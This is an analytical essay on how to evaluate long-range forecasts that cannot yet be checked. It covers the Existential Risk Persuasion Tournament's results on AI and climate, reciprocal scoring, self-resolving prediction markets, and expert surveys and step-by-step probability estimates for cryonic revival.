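A much larger set of recorded forecasts dates from 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, to which Tetlock belongs, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Others were "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier competitions, mostly on questions that were settled within a year or so. The participants answered 172 questions, some of them about risks as far off as 2100.

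The participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future, when their forecasts could soon be checked.

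By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 questions, and it reported the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the progress that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
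| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025 and have since solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

Specialists did better than superforecasters on all four AI outcomes, but these aren't four independent tests, because rapid progress in language models produced all of them. Anyone who underestimated that progress on one question was likely to underestimate it on the others.

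The forecasters were too hopeful about climate technology, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. So the errors don't support a general rule that forecasters are either too cautious or too hopeful about technology.

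Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat either of two simple methods, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow changes that continued. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

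### Short-range skill and views about 2100

The organizers had hoped to use the early results to judge opinions about the distant future, giving extra weight to answers about 2100 that were shared by people who forecast 2025 well. But the correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risks were all close to zero, so the scores so far are almost no help in deciding whose view of 2100 to trust.

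The accurate forecasters don't share a distinctive view, but this doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions. Skill may not carry over, or accurate people may have different assumptions about the rest of the century. To test directly whether skill carries over, somebody would have to score the forecasts for 2100.

The scores also partly reflect luck. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written by a participant in one of Tetlock's earlier tournaments, says that it takes on the order of 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The institute had 38, several of them closely related. If luck produced three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and beliefs would appear as only 0.2.

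More of the questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The institute can then compare the scores for 2025 and 2030 to see whether skill at three years carries over to eight, though eight years is still far short of 75.

### Early indicators

People who disagree about a distant event can look for an earlier event that would change their minds. They each make conditional forecasts: what they would believe about the distant event if the earlier one happened, and what they would believe if it didn't. Their present belief has to equal the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each:

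belief now = (chance of indicator × belief if it happens) + (chance it doesn't × belief if it doesn't)

Suppose a supporter gives revival by 2150 a 5% chance. They choose as an indicator the recovery of normal synaptic function in whole vitrified rabbit brains by 2035, which they give a 30% chance. Success would raise their estimate for revival to 10%, which accounts for 3 of the 5 percentage points (0.3 × 10%). The other 2 must come from the 70% of cases in which the indicator fails, so failure should lower their estimate to about 2.9% (2% ÷ 0.7). They would contradict themselves if they said that success would double their estimate but failure would leave it unchanged.

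The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work together to find questions, due to be resolved by 2030, whose answers would change their views the most. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptical group gave 0.12%. The participants expected the answer to one of their best questions to narrow that gap by only about one percentage point. The exercise measured how much they expected to learn by 2030, but it didn't settle their disagreement.

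Indicators have another weakness. In 2036 anybody could score the supporter's 30% forecast for rabbit brains, but the claim that success makes revival twice as likely would remain a judgment until 2150. The supporter should at least write that claim down beforehand, so that others can see whether the supporter's belief changes as much as promised.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, one if the US government requires masks and one if it doesn't. Forecasters might expect more deaths with a mask rule, even if they think masks save lives, because governments are more likely to impose the rule in a severe outbreak. Similarly, a forecaster may say revival is more likely if governments spend a billion dollars on it, even if they don't think the money would help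 much, because governments might only spend it after a breakthrough. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what would happen if somebody introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring doesn't require any event, unlike an early indicator, which needs one that people can observe soon. The organizers divide forecasters into two teams that can't communicate and ask everyone the same question. They then calculate each team's median forecast and pay each person according to how close they came to the other team's median.

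The idea is that a good forecaster who expects the other team to be careful and well informed can best predict that team's answer by working out the correct one. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the natural one for people to converge on when they all expect each other to aim for accuracy.

But forecasters rewarded for matching each other could also agree on a careless answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if their answers match. They could all work carefully and say 500 million, do a quick search and say 100 million, or make no effort and say zero. Once they agree on any of these answers, none of them can gain by changing theirs alone. If the others know that one of the three will always work carefully, they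 can win only by doing the same, so the method depends on recruiting such people.

In their first experiment, Karger's team asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. They told one group that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters, a second (the reciprocal group) that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third that a lottery would decide who won. They then scored the forecasts against the actual outcomes. On their main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal group.

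The experiment supports reciprocal scoring less directly than it seems to, because the two sides weren't predicting each other. Lehmann (2024) points this out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 methods of this kind. The participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they probably trusted to be close to the truth, while the superforecasters were competing for accuracy. The experiment also used forecasts for a month ahead, so it can't show how the method works when nobody knows much about the answer.

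In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters did predict each other's estimates of how many US deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Of the 19 forecasters who answered a full survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs.

Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt, but one of the questions could be checked against actual deaths. The forecasters' median for all US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 was 280,000, and the count was just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The teams agreed closely about the policies but badly underestimated the size of the epidemic, so forecasters who agree can still share the same error.

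### When agreement pays better than truth

Lehmann illustrates the general problem with a game in which two players see a picture of a lynx and earn money if they give it the same label. One player recognizes it as an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx" because she doubts that the other will recognize the species. The game rewards widely shared knowledge, so it discourages her from sharing the more specific knowledge she has.

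Karger's team answers that a larger team is more likely to include someone with rare knowledge. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). This argument works for an obscure article that a diligent reader might find, but not for an insight that only one person has or a fact that the other team has read and wrongly dismissed.

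Players can also learn to cheat. Lehmann describes an experiment with a related method, in which people played repeatedly for rewards based on matching reports. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, while people who received a flat fee reported more truthfully. This was a harsh test, because cheating was easy and honest reporting took no effort. Still, Lehmann finds the evidence for most of these methods sparse and weak, and he doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. More encouragingly, scoring people against the group's combined forecast improved accuracy on unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did.

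For revival, both teams might predict the opinion they expect to hear. If most forecasters think cryonics sounds foolish, someone with good evidence for it would lose money by saying so. Among cryonicists, the same would happen to someone with good evidence against it.

### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. This works badly for distant events because the money is tied up. At 5% interest, a dollar in 2100 is worth less than 3 cents now, so even a trader certain of revival by then wouldn't pay more than that. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) considers paying interest on traders' positions, though the forecast still couldn't be scored until the outcome was known.

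Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that can close without an outcome. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and gives a new probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. When it closes, the organizers treat the last forecast as if it were the answer.
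4. They pay earlier forecasters according to how much each one improved on the forecast before it. The last few people receive a flat fee instead.

If the final forecast is r, and somebody moved the market from p to q, their payment is proportional to

r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Suppose a forecaster moves the probability of revival from 10% to 20%. If the market ends at 25%, the formula gives +0.085, so they gain money. If the market ends at 10%, the formula gives −0.037, so they lose money.

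A forecaster might be tempted to mislead later forecasters. The flat fee limits this temptation by ensuring that several others, each with their own information, always forecast between a paid forecaster and the last one. Their information should outweigh the false signal. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough people in between, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everybody else is honest. If everybody repeats the same number, nobody improves on anyone else's forecast and the payments are zero.

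The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, that they start from the same beliefs, and that each person's private information is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed. The last assumption is doubtful for revival, because most forecasters would have read the same few experiments. A hundred people who all trusted the same mistaken paper could confidently move the market to the wrong probability and be rewarded for it.

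*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises concerns about the power of the last trader, whose forecast decides everyone else's payment, and about opening such a market to anyone. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call experiments the most important next step. Their theorem shows that the design can work under its assumptions, but not that real people will behave as the design requires. A newer proposal, *Evidence Markets* (2026), lets traders submit evidence as well as probabilities, which would at least allow outsiders to see why a price moved.

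### A wager for the year 2150

Some forecasters bet on the event itself. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad said that the first person to live to 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky, the demographer who doubts that life expectancy will keep rising as it has, disagreed. Each put $150 into an investment fund, and in 2016 they doubled their stakes. The fund goes to Austad or his heirs if somebody has reached 150 in sound mind by 2150, and otherwise to Olshansky or his heirs.

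The size of the prize depends on an uncertain growth rate. A fund worth $600 in 2016 would grow to about $414,000 by 2150 at 5% a year, or $211 million at 10%.

Austad and Olshansky turned a vague dispute about radical life extension into a dated claim that anyone with reliable birth records could check. It may be settled before 2150, because anyone who is 150 that year was born by 2000. If everyone born by then dies before reaching 150, Olshansky's side has won. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, had the longest confirmed life so far. Austad therefore needs somebody to break her record by about 2123 and then live almost three more decades.

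The bet between Austad and Olshansky is weak evidence of how confident either man is. With equal stakes, each should accept if he thinks his chance of winning is above 50%, whether he puts it at 51% or 99%. Neither is likely to live to see the result, so any reward for accuracy can only benefit their heirs or their reputations.

The bettors' motives could distort a similar bet on revival. Lehmann notes that an adviser who gets paid only if a company survives has a reason to say that it won't go bankrupt. Similarly, a cryonics customer may accept very poor odds when betting on their own revival, because if revival fails they will be dead and have no use for the money.

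## Expert surveys and step-by-step probability estimates

Researchers can ask informed people how likely they think parts of cryonic revival are. Anyone can also list the steps that revival requires, estimate a probability for each and multiply them. Both methods give an estimate now, but nobody can yet check whether it is right.

### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain keeps

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists. Thirty-three had published research related to engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The other 279 came from the abstract lists of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

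The researchers asked respondents to imagine an animal's brain that had been successfully preserved with aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation and could be stored indefinitely. They then asked how likely the brain was to "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%.

Respondents also estimated the chance that scientists could in theory build an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain". The scientists would have a detailed map of the preserved brain, but recordings of brain activity only from other animals of the same species. The median estimate was 40%, and it rose to 62% if the scientists had also recorded from the animal itself before preserving it. An emulation should need far more information than reading one memory does, so it is odd that the median for emulation was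 almost the same as the 41% for reading a memory. Many respondents may have been answering a simpler question in both cases, whether the brain's structure holds memories at all.

About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neuronal connections and synaptic strengths. But only 46% agreed that anyone could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, even one that recorded every biomolecule, and 32% disagreed.

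Answers to the main question clustered around 10% and around 75%, so the median of 41% isn't typical of either group. A median can also be unstable when opinion splits like this. If 48 of 100 people say 10% and 52 say 75%, the median is 75%. If four of the 52 switch to 10%, the median drops to 10%, while the average only falls from 44% to 41%. The survey's median is steadier than the one in this example because its answers were more spread out. A reader who can't tell which group is right might still reasonably estimate about 40%, but should expect to revise that estimate substantially once there is evidence that favors one side.

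Respondents also tended to think that their colleagues agreed with them, with a correlation of 0.76 between their own estimates and their predictions of other people's. This would be a problem for reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers, because people in both groups would expect to score well by repeating what they already believed.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked when somebody would first emulate a member of three species. These are the median years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident:

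| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are less precise than they look because respondents had to choose from a list that rose in ten-year steps to 2095 and then offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never".

### What doctors think

In October 2025 the same three researchers surveyed 334 US doctors through Sermo, an online platform for health workers. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* reports that 27.9% of the doctors found it plausible that preservation "could potentially allow for some form of revival in the future", while 47.0% found it implausible.

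The researchers described an elderly patient with a healthy mind. A team preserves the patient within minutes of a cardiac arrest, and scans and biopsies then show that the brain is intact down to its synapses, with its key molecules in place. The doctors estimated the chance that the brain still held "a significant amount" of the information behind the patient's memory and personality, enough for some future technology, however distant, to have a chance of reviving the patient. Their median estimate was 25.5%.

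That wording combines the information claim with the physics claim. A doctor who was sure the information survived but thought nobody could ever use it might have answered 0%. The scenario also leaves out most of what goes wrong in practice, since no cryonics organization can show that a patient's whole brain is intact down to the synapses.

### Neither survey asked whether revival will happen

The researchers didn't ask either group whether anyone will revive a stored person. The question about dates comes closest, but the first person scientists emulate could be a volunteer whose brain they had studied for years rather than someone who died in 2026.

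A reader who wants to turn the doctors' answer into a forecast has to supply the other probabilities. Suppose a customer has a 50% chance of being as well preserved as the imaginary patient, and a 30% chance that storage succeeds, the technology is developed and someone is willing to revive them. The customer's chance of revival is then 0.255 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 4%.

People often skip this step. A forum post about the neuroscientists is titled *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial*. In his popular essay *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying*, Zeleznikow-Johnston writes that he and his colleagues asked doctors "how likely preservation is to work". Even the journal article on the doctors refers to an estimate of "25.5% revival success" and compares it with the 22% of patients who survive to hospital admission after CPR outside a hospital.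 The article concedes that the two kinds of uncertainty differ, but the comparison is still misleading because researchers counted the CPR survivors, whereas the 25.5% is an opinion about one of the conditions for success.

### Who answered and who wrote the questions

Only 12.1% of the engram researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasm for brain preservation can't explain who started the survey. But about a quarter of those who started didn't finish, and some may have left when they saw the questions. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that people who stopped after the opening questions had similar ages and publication records to those who finished, but the two groups may still have had different opinions.

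The doctors knew the subject in advance, because the title of their invitation mentioned "preservation procedures post declaration of death". The survey may therefore have attracted both supporters and people who wanted to object. Doctors who said they were more familiar with preservation gave higher estimates, though the correlation was weak (0.26). The researchers suggest that learning about preservation may make doctors more confident in it, or that doctors who already like the idea may read more about it. The neuroscientists' answers give some support to the second explanation, because their invitation hid the topic and their self-rated expertise in preservation had almost no correlation with their estimates (−0.01).

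All three researchers have ties to the field. Kendziorra is chief executive of Tomorrow.bio, which sells cryopreservation. McKenzie works for Sparks Brain Preservation, a nonprofit provider, and Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. They published their full questionnaires, so anyone can check the wording. But they chose what to ask, and both of their best-known figures are for preservation under ideal conditions.

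People who work in the field are even more hopeful. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 of them, nearly half of those invited, for *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. On average, they saw a 38% chance that today's methods lose too much information even under ideal conditions, which leaves 62% for success. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose this work are likely to be optimistic about it. Engram researchers, who know most about the question, had a median of 30%, compared with 50% for the conference group, though a difference that large could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

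### Multiplying the steps

Cryonicists have long tried to estimate the whole chance of success by breaking it into steps. The rule is

chance of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2 if step 1 works) × P(step 3 if steps 1 and 2 work) × …

Seven steps with a 90% chance each give a combined chance of 48%, and seven at 80% give 21%, so a modest change of opinion about every step more than halves the result. Econlib's *I don’t want to achieve immortality through my work* describes the economist Robin Hanson explaining his calculation as a cryonics version of the Drake equation. That equation multiplies seven variables to estimate how many civilizations in our galaxy we could communicate with.

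*Cryonics Probabilities*, a spreadsheet by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, includes an example from the LessWrong user jimrandomh. He gives a 30% chance of an insurmountable technical obstacle, 25% of social collapse or extinction, 20% that society chooses not to revive people, 15% that the brain is badly damaged or never frozen, 10% that the company makes a serious mistake, 5% of a ban, and 5% that a person is more than their brain. None of these is above 30%, but together they give a 71% chance of failure.

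In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman explains how to keep such a list from counting the same disaster twice. Each estimate assumes that everything earlier on the list went well, so the chance that a storage company fails covers only failures in a society that hasn't collapsed. He then collected estimates from five other people and compared them with his own in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*:

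| Person | Chance that revival fails overall | Chance that preservation keeps too little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kelly | 35% | 0% |
| Jim | 80% | 35% |
| Mick | 89% | 15% |
| Julia | 96% | 60% |
| Ben | 98% | 33% |
| Jeff (Kaufman) | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Kaufman identifies preservation as the step on which he differs most from the others. He was more hopeful about it until he read a single comment on LessWrong. If he adopted Kelly's view of that step, his estimate of the chance of success would rise 20-fold, from about 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 75. Kelly's own estimate is 65%, nearly 50 times higher still, so they must also disagree widely about the other steps.

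### Merkle's 85% and Hanson's 4%

In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle puts the chance of success at 85% or higher if the patient is reasonably well preserved and molecular nanotechnology arrives more or less as expected and is used for revival. His estimate excludes "dystopian futures". He admits that good preservation is perhaps the most questionable assumption, since relatives, coroners or distance can prevent it.

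Hanson gives his own estimates for eight steps in *Cryonics Chances* (2024), and they multiply to 4%. Here they are beside Merkle's views:

| Step | Hanson | Merkle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person dies where a team can reach them soon | 90% | Assumes it |
| A competent team preserves them | 90% | Assumes it |
| Preservation keeps enough information | 50% | Very likely after a short delay |
| A sufficiently advanced civilization arises | 80% | Assumes it |
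| That civilization chooses to revive them | 90% | Assumes it |
| Organizations keep them stored until then | 15% | Sees only a small risk of failure |
| Life after revival is good enough | 95% | Leaves it out |
| The person values that life enough now | 95% | Leaves it out |

Merkle's conditions explain little of the difference. If Hanson granted all four steps that Merkle assumes, his total would rise only from 4% to 7%. If he also thought that storage was certain to last, it would rise to 45%. The two men therefore disagree mainly about storage, and second about whether preservation keeps enough information.

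On storage, Merkle notes that Alcor has existed since 1972. Hanson expects falling populations to slow innovation for several centuries, so patients will have to wait much longer. Alcor's survival so far is weak evidence that it will last that long. An organization with a 0.2% risk of failing each year has a 55% chance of lasting 300 years, while one with a 0.6% risk has a 16% chance. But the safer organization would have had a 90% chance of surviving from 1972 to 2026 and the riskier one 72%, so Alcor's survival favors the lower risk by a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. Hanson would rather avoid the problem by preserving brains chemically, so that they can be kept near room temperature without an organization to look after them. He thinks this would raise his total to 18%, because he expects emulation to be the first way of reviving anyone.

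Merkle is more confident in the information claim than any group in the surveys. He puts the risk of serious memory loss from dementia at roughly 10%, which implies a combined probability of about 94% (0.85 ÷ 0.90) for everything else he hasn't assumed, including the information claim. The comparable figures, both for ideal conditions, are 62% for people who work on preservation and 41% for neuroscientists.

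### Leaving steps out and counting them twice

Quoting Merkle's 85% without its conditions gives too high an estimate because it leaves out steps. If each of his three main conditions had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before, the overall estimate would be about 29%.

People can also make an estimate too low by treating linked steps as independent. Merkle gives the example of someone who multiplies the chances that civilization survives, that the cryonics organization survives, and that somebody has the resources to revive the patient. If the organization survives, civilization must have survived too, and the resources probably exist.

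Ignoring the correlation between steps can change an estimate a lot. Suppose the future is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable to cryonics, and that each of three steps has a 90% chance of working in a favorable future and a 10% chance in an unfavorable one. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. The correct chance that all three work is 36.5%, because one success makes a favorable future more likely, and with it the other successes.

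McKenzie and colleagues asked the 22 practitioners to consider somebody who dies within the next month, and to estimate the chance that each of 11 problems would prevent revival if everything else went well. The average answers ranged from 22% for the collapse of technological civilization to 38% for inadequate preservation even in the ideal case. Others included dying too far from any provider (36%), failure of the storage organization (33%) and human extinction (32%). Multiplying the chances of avoiding each problem gives about a 2% chance of avoiding all 11, but McKenzie and colleagues warn against this calculation because the problems are strongly linked.

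Their warning is right, but the answers still imply a low chance of success, however closely the problems are linked. If one problem has a 38% chance of occurring when everything else goes well, the chance that only this problem occurs is 0.61 times the chance of complete success (0.38 ÷ 0.62). For all 11 problems, these ratios add up to 4.8. Complete success and the 11 ways of failing through a single problem can't happen together, so their chances can't total more than 100%. This limits the chance of complete success to 1 ÷ 5.8, or 17%. The limit would be higher if respondents ignored the instruction to assume that everything else went well.

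Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for arguments that make an outcome look very unlikely by dividing it into many stages. His example was a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's overall chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method was clearly flawed. A candidate who survives the first four stages has turned out to be much stronger than expected, so his chances in the last two should be well above 50%. People also hesitate to give any stage a 99% chance, even when that is the right estimate, so every extra stage lowers the total too much.

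Something like this seems to have happened when Hanson ran online polls about his eight steps. He asked people to estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones had gone well, and also to estimate the total chance directly. The product of the typical step estimates was about 60 times smaller than the typical direct estimate. For the step in which organizations keep a person stored for long enough, respondents gave a median chance of only 2.7%. The polls can't show which total was nearer the truth, but respondents clearly didn't have one consistent set of beliefs.

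However, the objection doesn't work against every long list. Six of Hanson's eight steps multiply to 53%, so his total is low because of his doubts about the other two, storage and information. Someone who disagrees with him would do better to dispute those two estimates than the number of steps.

A list of steps can also hide alternative routes, since revival needs only one method to work. McKenzie and colleagues asked the practitioners whether three methods would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. The average estimates were 62% for emulation, 53% for repair with molecular nanotechnology and 23% for a less detailed form of cell repair. If the methods were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 86%. But this calculation is too optimistic, and adding methods helps much less than it implies, because all three fail if preservation has destroyed the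 information. Simply multiplying the probabilities of the steps is too pessimistic, because the steps are linked too.

### Expertise without feedback

Experts usually earn trust by making judgments and finding out whether they were right. Nobody has had that chance with revival.

Experts can disagree widely even in fields where they get feedback. In *Doctors Are Inconsistent in Estimating Survival after CPR*, 137 doctors at two English hospitals estimated patients' chances of survival in six imaginary cases. In three of the cases, the answers ranged from under 1% to 95%. Since doctors disagreed this much in a field where people see every day whether resuscitation succeeds, we shouldn't expect much precision from a doctor's estimate of revival in the distant future.

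Sometimes acting on a prediction makes it impossible to test. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,391 patients who were still in a coma after doctors restarted their hearts. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Outside experts later judged that 64% of those who died had had some chance of recovery, but nobody can check that judgment either. Similarly, if a doctor advises a patient that cryonic preservation is hopeless and the patient chooses cremation, nobody will ever learn whether the advice was right.

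Experts still know useful things about parts of the problem. Neuroscientists see the results when an experiment erases or artificially triggers a memory, so their views on where memories are stored are based partly on feedback. Doctors know how people die and how often end-of-life plans go wrong, but the researchers asked them about memory storage in a patient for whom everything had gone right. The neuroscientists' 41% is therefore better evidence about the information claim than the doctors' 25.5%, though neither group has seen anybody read a memory from a preserved brain.

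Some of the experts' forecasts can be checked in 2040, which will help test their judgment. About 60% of the practitioners gave at least an even chance that by then someone will have cooled a mammal's brain, rewarmed it and recorded more than an hour of lifelike activity across it. Everyone who answered another question gave at least an even chance that by 2040 researchers will have shown, in several donated human brains, that aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation preserves neural connections throughout the brain. Neither result would show that memories survive.

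## What an unchecked prediction is good for

A person with a few months to live can't wait for results due in 2040. They have to choose burial, cremation or preservation now, and if they put off the choice they will die without being preserved. A healthy 30-year-old can follow the research for another ten years and will probably still be alive to decide. The dying person therefore has more use for a forecast of revival today, although neither is likely to see it checked.

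### The break-even rule

A simple rule for gambles of this kind is to accept if

probability of success × value of success > cost

Suppose preservation costs $200,000 and a customer values revival at $10 million. Preservation is worth buying if the chance of revival is above 2% (200,000 ÷ 10,000,000). If the customer has only a 50% chance of a good preservation, and a bad one rules out revival, the chance of revival after a good preservation must be above 4%.

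The customer doesn't need a precise forecast to use this rule. Somebody who can't decide between 5% and 30% should buy either way. But the answer depends as much on the value they choose as on the probability:

| Value of revival to the customer | Break-even chance of revival | Break-even chance after a good preservation, if that is half likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 20% | 40% |
| $10 million | 2% | 4% |
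| $100 million | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Economists get values for a life, such as $10 million, from how people treat small risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying values their life at $10 million by this measure. The same person might refuse to pay $200,000 for a 2% chance of revival, which also works out to $10 million per life, because $200,000 may be most of what they own.

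A revived life might also be worth less than the present one. Gorski points out on Respectful Insolence that a revived person would have lost everyone they knew, and might not speak the language or be able to earn a living. Merkle expects revived people to be healthy and to have friends among the other patients. If he is right, they might have centuries ahead of them, which could be worth far more than $10 million.

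A customer who can't settle on a value for revival can use the rule to calculate how high it would have to be to justify the price. At Sandberg's 10%, a $200,000 preservation makes sense for anyone who values revival above $2 million. At Hanson's 4% the threshold is $5 million, and at Kaufman's 1 in 1,500 it is $300 million.

### The treated group or the control group

Most people can't wait a century for the results of Merkle's clinical trial, so he asks whether they would rather be in the experimental group or the control group. Someone who signs up will live if cryonics works and lose the life insurance money if it doesn't, while someone who does nothing will die either way.

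This argument correctly treats doing nothing as a choice with a known outcome. But it includes no probabilities, and without them the same reasoning would justify almost anything a dying person could buy. Gorski rejects the comparison with a medical trial and compares cryonics customers to the pharaohs, who spent enormous sums on tombs so that they could live again. A pharaoh could have used Merkle's table to justify building a pyramid. The case for choosing cryonics over a pyramid therefore requires evidence that preservation keeps something revival could use.

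Cryonics also lacks some of the usual protections of a trial. Researchers normally test a treatment on animals first and plan when to report the results. Merkle concedes that cryonics has no preliminary results, even from animals, to show whether revival will work.

### Objections to the gamble

Gorski's main complaint about the money is that people could use it to improve their lives now or leave it to their heirs. The break-even rule can account for this if the cost is taken to be the value of the money's best alternative use. If a customer thinks $200,000 would do $2 million worth of good elsewhere, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%.

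Cryonics can also take hope and time away from other things. A dying person may spend their last weeks arranging for a preservation team instead of being with their family. The best-preserved patients would probably be those who choose the time of their death, so a customer may also give up some weeks of life. The rule should include these losses as well as the money spent.

A more general objection is that a large enough value can justify anything. If a customer values revival at $1 trillion because they expect to live for a million years, the threshold falls to 1 in 5 million. By the same rule, they should also pay a magician $200,000, since they could hardly be sure that his chance of success was lower than 1 in 5 million. One commenter on Gorski's article called cryonics a secular version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to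 believe in God.

The objection is serious for anyone who relies on an enormous value to make up for a tiny probability. It has little force against someone who gives revival a 5% chance based on laboratory evidence and values it at $10 million. They may be wrong about the 5%, but they are reasoning the way a patient does when considering a risky operation.

Sellers also benefit when their claims are never tested. Gorski describes an industry that caters to the fear of death, and reports a price of about $28,000 at the Cryonics Institute. A surgeon whose patients keep dying loses business, but cryonics customers can't report that the procedure failed. Alcor is a nonprofit, which weakens the motive to oversell but doesn't remove it, since its staff still need members. Companies could give customers something to check by publishing brain scans and tissue samples from every case, including the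 bad ones.

### False hope and false despair

Critics often sum up these worries by accusing cryonics organizations of selling false hope. Biostasis' *The False Hope of Cryonics*, originally a 2017 column for *Cryonics* magazine, argues that the accusation makes sense only if revival is impossible or at least highly unlikely, and that nobody has shown this. It says the critics spread "false despair" by refusing to engage with the arguments, and that they judge cryonics by its worst cases, as if nobody could do better.

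The column is right about the worst cases, but it sets the wrong standard for false hope. Revival can be highly unlikely and still worth paying for, as the 2% threshold shows. Hope is false when it goes beyond the evidence, so a customer who pays for a 3% chance of revival has false hope if they believe the chance is 85%, but not if they know it is 3%. A researcher could test whether customers have false hope by asking new ones what they think their chance is and comparing their answers with independent experts' estimates.

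The column encourages some of this overconfidence. It says "it is reasonable to expect" that the conditions for success will be met, and it also says that the brain structures critical to identity show no major changes for hours after the heart stops. But Song's animal experiments suggest that good preservation has to start within about 12 minutes.

### Choosing what to research

Armies also have to act on forecasts long before anyone can score them. Kott and Perconti explain that a major US weapons program takes about 20 years to go from concept to first use, and that the science behind it often takes another ten or more. An army that chooses research topics now is therefore forecasting, implicitly or explicitly, what will matter around 2050. If the forecast is wrong, the army may face an enemy with better weapons.

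Kott and Perconti's loosest measure of accuracy, by which 89% of the forecasts succeeded, may be the most relevant for this purpose, because a research manager can use a forecast that gets the direction right even if the date is wrong.

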